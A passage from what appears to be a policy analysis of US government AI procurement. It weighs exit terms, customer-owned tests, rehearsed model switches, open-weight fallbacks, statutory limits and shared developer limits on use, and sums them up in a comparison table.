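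Such a term would do little to weaken a developer's usage limits. Customers might still punish the developers that disclose most, but a developer would have less to gain from keeping quiet if every supplier had the same duty to disclose and faced a penalty for concealment.

In the worked example, a transition period matters more than any other exit term because it makes leaving worthwhile. The agency also needs the right to stop using the model immediately, because continued service doesn't help if the model is too dangerous to use.

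A guaranteed transition takes away the developer's threat of a sudden stop, but it doesn't have to suspend the limits on use. The contract could require the developer to keep supplying the model during the transition, but only for permitted uses. Neither side could then use the end of the contract to extract a concession. This works best where the developer runs the model and can block particular requests. On a classified network like the Pentagon's, the developer would again have to trust the customer to respect the limits.

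Contracts between companies may also determine who can leave. Tillipman notes that when a government uses a model through an integrator, the terms may be in a separate agreement between the integrator and the developer. A government that wants a transition period or notice of faults has to make sure this agreement provides them too.

### Interfaces, tests and rehearsals

OMB suggests that agencies favour suppliers with well-defined interfaces. A neutral interface like OpenRouter's makes it easy to redirect requests to another model, but that is only the first step in replacing a model, and it doesn't show whether the new answers are worse.

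Customers therefore need tests of their own. M-25-22 requires agencies to use their own data when they independently evaluate a supplier's AI, and says the supplier should not have access to it. This prevents a developer from training its model on the test questions. Much of the material may already be in the agency's files, because GSA's June draft counted everything the government submits to a model and everything the model produces as government data (Alston Privacy). The draft also gave the government ownership of that data and of any custom development (PubKGroup). A year of prompts, with answers that staff have corrected, would make a good test of a replacement.

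Such tests can reveal that a new version of the current model is worse, and they let AI agents do more of the work of switching to another model. They do little to strengthen or weaken usage limits. An agency could include lawful requests it expects to make and discover any refusals before it signs. Such testing would also address part of the Pentagon's worry about secret changes to Claude, though no set of tests covers every situation.

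An agency has to try switching to find out whether it can. Every few months, it could send a day's ordinary requests to the second model, ask the people who rely on the answers to judge them, and record every program that fails. The test should include contractors, who had trouble finding both Claude and Kaspersky's code in their products. M-25-22 tells agencies to consider requiring contractors to disclose their use of AI, and those disclosures would give the agency a starting point for the test.

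There is little public evidence on what rehearsals cost or how often agencies hold them, but the worked example gives a rough idea of what they might be worth. Suppose that practice cuts the time a deeply integrated agency needs to switch from six months to two. If the agency ever has to stop using its model at once, it will have a rival worth 9.5 a month for four months when it would otherwise have relied on older methods worth 4, a gain of 22. With a 10% chance of such an emergency over the 24 months, the practice is worth about 2.2, or roughly a third of the cost of a full switch. That would justify regular trials on a sample of the work, but probably not a second working copy of everything.

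The rehearsal would also reduce the developer's leverage. Under the threat of a sudden stop, the agency would tolerate limits that caused it monthly losses of up to 2.83 before the rehearsal, but only up to 1.32 after it.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a customer that runs its own copy can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. The copy may not match the best closed models, but the better it is as a fallback, the easier it is to stop using an unsafe model immediately.

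US agencies may find it hard to use some of the strongest candidates for a replacement model. Several of the open models in the replacement experiments, including DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, come from Chinese companies. GSA's clause restricts foreign control over AI, and Will reported that it relaxes some of these requirements for "fully open" models, whose code and training data are public along with their weights. Models with only their weights public don't get that exception. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had raised concerns in the summer that the June draft might exclude open-source AI, Will reported. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the government's data, not the origin of the model.

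GSA has a fair reason to be cautious, because customers can't easily tell what a model learned from data they have never seen. An agency that left an unsafe model for an open one would also lose some of the help it gets from a developer. Nobody would be obliged to report new faults or supply a corrected version, so the agency would have to do more of its own testing.

Open-weight models make it harder for a developer to prevent a use, because they can give an agency a better fallback. If the fallback in the worked example is worth 8 a month instead of 4, the burden that the agency will accept under threat of a sudden stop falls from 2.83 to 1.5. The developer of the open model may write limits into its licence, but it usually can't enforce them either, because it can't see what happens on a customer's computers.

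### Limits set by law

A statute that forbade a use would apply whichever model the government chose, so agencies could have as many suppliers as they liked, and drop an unsafe model quickly, without weakening the limit. Such a statute would also fit the Pentagon's existing contracts. A contract that allows all lawful uses stops allowing a use when Congress makes it unlawful, so one law could change the terms for every developer at once.

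Tillipman argues for public law because a contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it without public debate. OpenAI rewrote its terms on surveillance after a backlash, not after any formal legal review. She thinks Congress and the courts should settle questions about surveillance and lethal targeting, because procurement law was never designed to settle them.

An agency's own rules are a weaker substitute. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the Department of Homeland Security prohibits improper large-scale surveillance with AI, but that its new directive lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including this one. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver would need no independent review or notice to Congress and would have no expiry date. The directive does require waivers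 to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer could not waive a statute unless Congress allowed it.

Setting limits by statute also addresses the complaint that private companies should not decide what an elected government may do. But a developer may not get the limits it wants. Congress might do nothing for years, or might expressly permit a use the developer considers dangerous. The developer could still refuse to take part, but it would have to accept that elected representatives had decided against it.

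Enforcement is the harder problem. Tillipman observes that when the government uses a system, it is the first, and often the only, interpreter of what is lawful. On a classified network, the people under surveillance may never find out, so they can't sue. A law could require agencies to keep records that inspectors general and congressional committees can examine, and could protect employees who report violations. Its definition of surveillance would also have to cover information about Americans that a model returns without being asked for it. These checks would be slower than a filter that blocks a request, but they wouldn't depend on a developer's access or its willingness to lose a customer.

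### Limits that developers share

If every leading developer set the same limits on use, the government couldn't avoid them by changing suppliers, though it could still drop a developer whose model was unsafe. For a developer, this would be the most powerful arrangement short of a statute, but it would fail if one capable company refused to join. OpenAI's Sam Altman expected at least one competitor to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. The government might also avoid the limits by using an open-weight model.

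The democratic objection is stronger against shared terms among all developers than against one company's terms. A government that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from OpenAI, but if every developer agreed to the same terms, a few executives could in effect forbid something that Congress allows. Supporters could reply that the terms would be public, could cover only a few extreme uses, and that Congress could override them. The government could also train its own model, though that would be slow and expensive.

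Competition law is another obstacle. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint refusal to sell except on certain terms may count. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had together refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. It might help developers to point out that the lawyers wanted money for themselves, whereas a ban on mass surveillance wouldn't raise prices, but the engineers' case suggests that good intentions wouldn't be enough.

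Developers can reach similar terms in safer ways. Each can adopt a limit by itself, and rivals are generally allowed to lobby together for a law. Pressure from employees and users can also push several companies toward similar limits. Tillipman reports that hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and that users organised a boycott before OpenAI amended its agreement. Limits adopted this way are easier to defend in court than an agreement between companies, but each company can drop its own when the pressure fades.

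The government could also write common limits into its standard contracts. Developers would not have to agree among themselves, and officials accountable to voters would choose the terms. But the Pentagon and GSA are now mainly using their standard terms to widen what they may do with a model.

### The measures compared

The ratings below are judgements from the evidence and the worked example, and they assume that each measure works as intended.

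| Measure | Does it help the customer drop an unsafe model? | What does it do to the developer's limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved second source | Yes, if it is ready for the same task and lacks the same fault | Makes refusing safer, but less likely to prevent the use |
| Guaranteed transition period | Yes, unless the model is too dangerous to keep using | Removes the threat of a sudden stop; limits can stay in force meanwhile |
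| Right to suspend use at any time | Yes, if the customer has a fallback | Little direct effect |
| Portable data and prompts | Somewhat; prompts may need adapting | Weakens leverage slightly |
| Right to return to an earlier version | Yes, if the fault is new | Lets the customer reject new refusals |
| Notice of newly found faults | Yes; few customers could find them alone | Little effect |
| Duty to stop non-compliant uses | Somewhat; waivers and reclassification weaken it | Little effect |
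| Neutral interface | Somewhat; it covers only the first step | Weakens leverage slightly |
| Tests owned by the customer | Yes; they reveal faults and speed up conversion | Mostly neutral; they can expose refusals before signing |
| Rehearsed switch | Yes; it shortens the delay | Weakens leverage, especially the threat of a sudden stop |
| Open-weight fallback | Yes, if the customer can test and maintain it | Weakens leverage; the open model's own limits are hard to enforce |
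| Statute forbidding a use | Little direct effect, but makes it safe to have many suppliers | Strengthens limits that Congress shares, if someone can detect violations |
| Common terms across developers | Little direct effect; the customer can still change supplier | Strengthens limits until one capable developer stays out |
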